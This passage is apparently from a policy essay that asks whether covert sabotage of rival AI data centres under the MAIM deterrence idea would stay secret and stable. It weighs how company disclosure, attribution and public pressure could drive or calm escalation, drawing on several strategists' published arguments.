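The cadets were also willing to guess who was responsible. Of the 245 who read about insurgents with no named sponsor, 58% thought a state was behind them. Most of these named Iran or China, and 29 named China even though it had no obvious connection to the story. The share blaming China would surely be much higher after an unexplained fire at an American data centre, because China is America's main rival in AI.

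None of these experiments involved a data centre or a company that revealed an attack when its government wanted it kept secret. People may also be more willing to retaliate in a questionnaire than when their own country could suffer the consequences.

### When disclosure has a calming effect

Publicity can also prevent escalation, most obviously by correcting false rumours. If people believed China had destroyed the whole Abilene campus, the owner's report that a fire had damaged only one of eight buildings would make the attack look less like the start of a war. Satellite images would let outsiders check the claim. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos argued in *Private Eyes in the Sky* (2021) that commercial satellites weaken governments' control over what the public knows about foreign policy. This loss of control could restrain a government that wanted to exaggerate the damage as well as one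 that wanted to hide it.

In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks uncertainty about rivals' capabilities is more dangerous than the capabilities themselves, and that a more transparent race could be more stable. Accurate reports of damage would reduce one kind of uncertainty, but the attacker would also learn from them how well the attack had worked. A state that learned it had delayed its rival by a year might stop there, while one that learned its rival would recover in a week might attack again. Companies could reduce this risk by describing the damage to their services without listing the chips they had lost.

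An accident report can be even more valuable. Suppose a battery fire destroys a data hall during a crisis over Taiwan, and half of Congress blames China. The White House would struggle to convince people that the fire was an accident, because they would suspect it of trying to avoid a war. The owner might be more convincing, because a listed company that knowingly blames a battery for an arson risks a fraud case, and its insurers will send their own engineers to inspect the battery. The legal and insurance checks that make sabotage hard to hide also make an accident easier to prove. However, a convincing investigation can take months, and the crisis may be over by then.

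Companies can also limit what they say. In March 2026, Amazon issued a statement that mentioned drones without accusing Iran. After a covert attack, a company could similarly say only what was damaged and that the police were investigating. Customers would have the information they needed, and both governments could negotiate without a public accusation to defend. This would work best if the president also avoided naming a suspect.

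### Whether covert sabotage is a stable step in MAIM

Hendrycks and his co-authors placed covert sabotage near the bottom of MAIM's escalation ladder because they expected it to slow a rival with little diplomatic trouble. For this step to be stable, the sabotage has to do enough damage to matter, and the rival government has to understand it as a warning. The public also has to stay calm, either because it doesn't know about the sabotage or because it doesn't know whom to blame.

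In an AI Frontiers reply to several critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a state from racing ahead even if it never finds out who the saboteur is. This is partly right. A developer that keeps losing training runs to intruders has less reason to start another, whoever they are, but only if it knows there are intruders. If the sabotage is so well hidden that the developer blames its own engineers, it will fix the supposed mistake and carry on.

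They also describe early sabotage as a message that the rival has crossed a line. Attribution does matter for that purpose, because if Washington can't tell whether China or Russia corrupted a training run, it doesn't know whose line it has crossed or whom to negotiate with. The attacker could solve this by admitting responsibility in private, which is close to the hidden communication that Carson describes. But its rival could then publish the confession whenever that became useful.

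Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments grasp how dangerous superintelligence would be. States could then openly justify sabotage as self-defence, and exposure would do them less harm. That may happen eventually, but in 2026 an American president would still struggle to tell voters that China had the right to burn down a building in Texas.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that states would dare carry out such attacks. They point out that the American nuclear strategy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They also describe an alternative strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. In the model above, such a promise increases the attacker's loss from exposure. If that loss doubles to 20, the expected payoff of the secret fire is negative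 even with one channel, since 5 − 0.3 × 20 is −1.

A public promise to retaliate and a chain of companies that can't keep secrets are each manageable alone, but together they would be dangerous if an attack happened anyway, because they leave the government very little room for a mistake. The government can ignore an attack that nobody knows about, but once a company discloses it, the government must either retaliate or break its word in front of everyone, including the attacker. It might have to choose before it knew for certain who the attacker was.

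Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, is also sceptical. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he notes that attacks small or subtle enough to hide may also achieve less. He warns states against secretly attacking a serious rival unless they are ready for exposure and escalation. He also thinks the ability to identify attackers is clearly desirable. This is surely correct for a government that wants to deter sabotage, but a government that wants to avoid retaliating benefits from a firm attribution only while it stays private. Once public, it removes the doubt that might have restrained demands for retaliation.

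Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects to threatening a rival's AI projects at all. He fears that such threats would make each side so suspicious of the other that a misreading could start a war. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while improving their intelligence gathering and making their infrastructure harder to destroy. Commercial ownership could help enforce such a promise, since a company might expose a violation that its government wanted to overlook. This would work better for American data centres than for Chinese ones, because Beijing has more power than Washington to silence an owner.

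Mazarr also recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, which would make an attack harder to carry out and harder for outsiders to verify. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, so that sabotage kills fewer people. Remote sites also have fewer bystanders who could record an attack. Both effects would lower public pressure to retaliate, though having fewer witnesses might also tempt an attacker who was worried about getting caught.

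Covert sabotage therefore seems stable only for small attacks. Corruption of part of a training run could remain known only to two governments, or to one company, but would rarely delay a rival by six months. A fire big enough to cause that delay would be on the news the same day. A state planning such a fire should expect the public to know about the attack but not who did it, and its rival's voters to spend weeks drawing their own conclusions.
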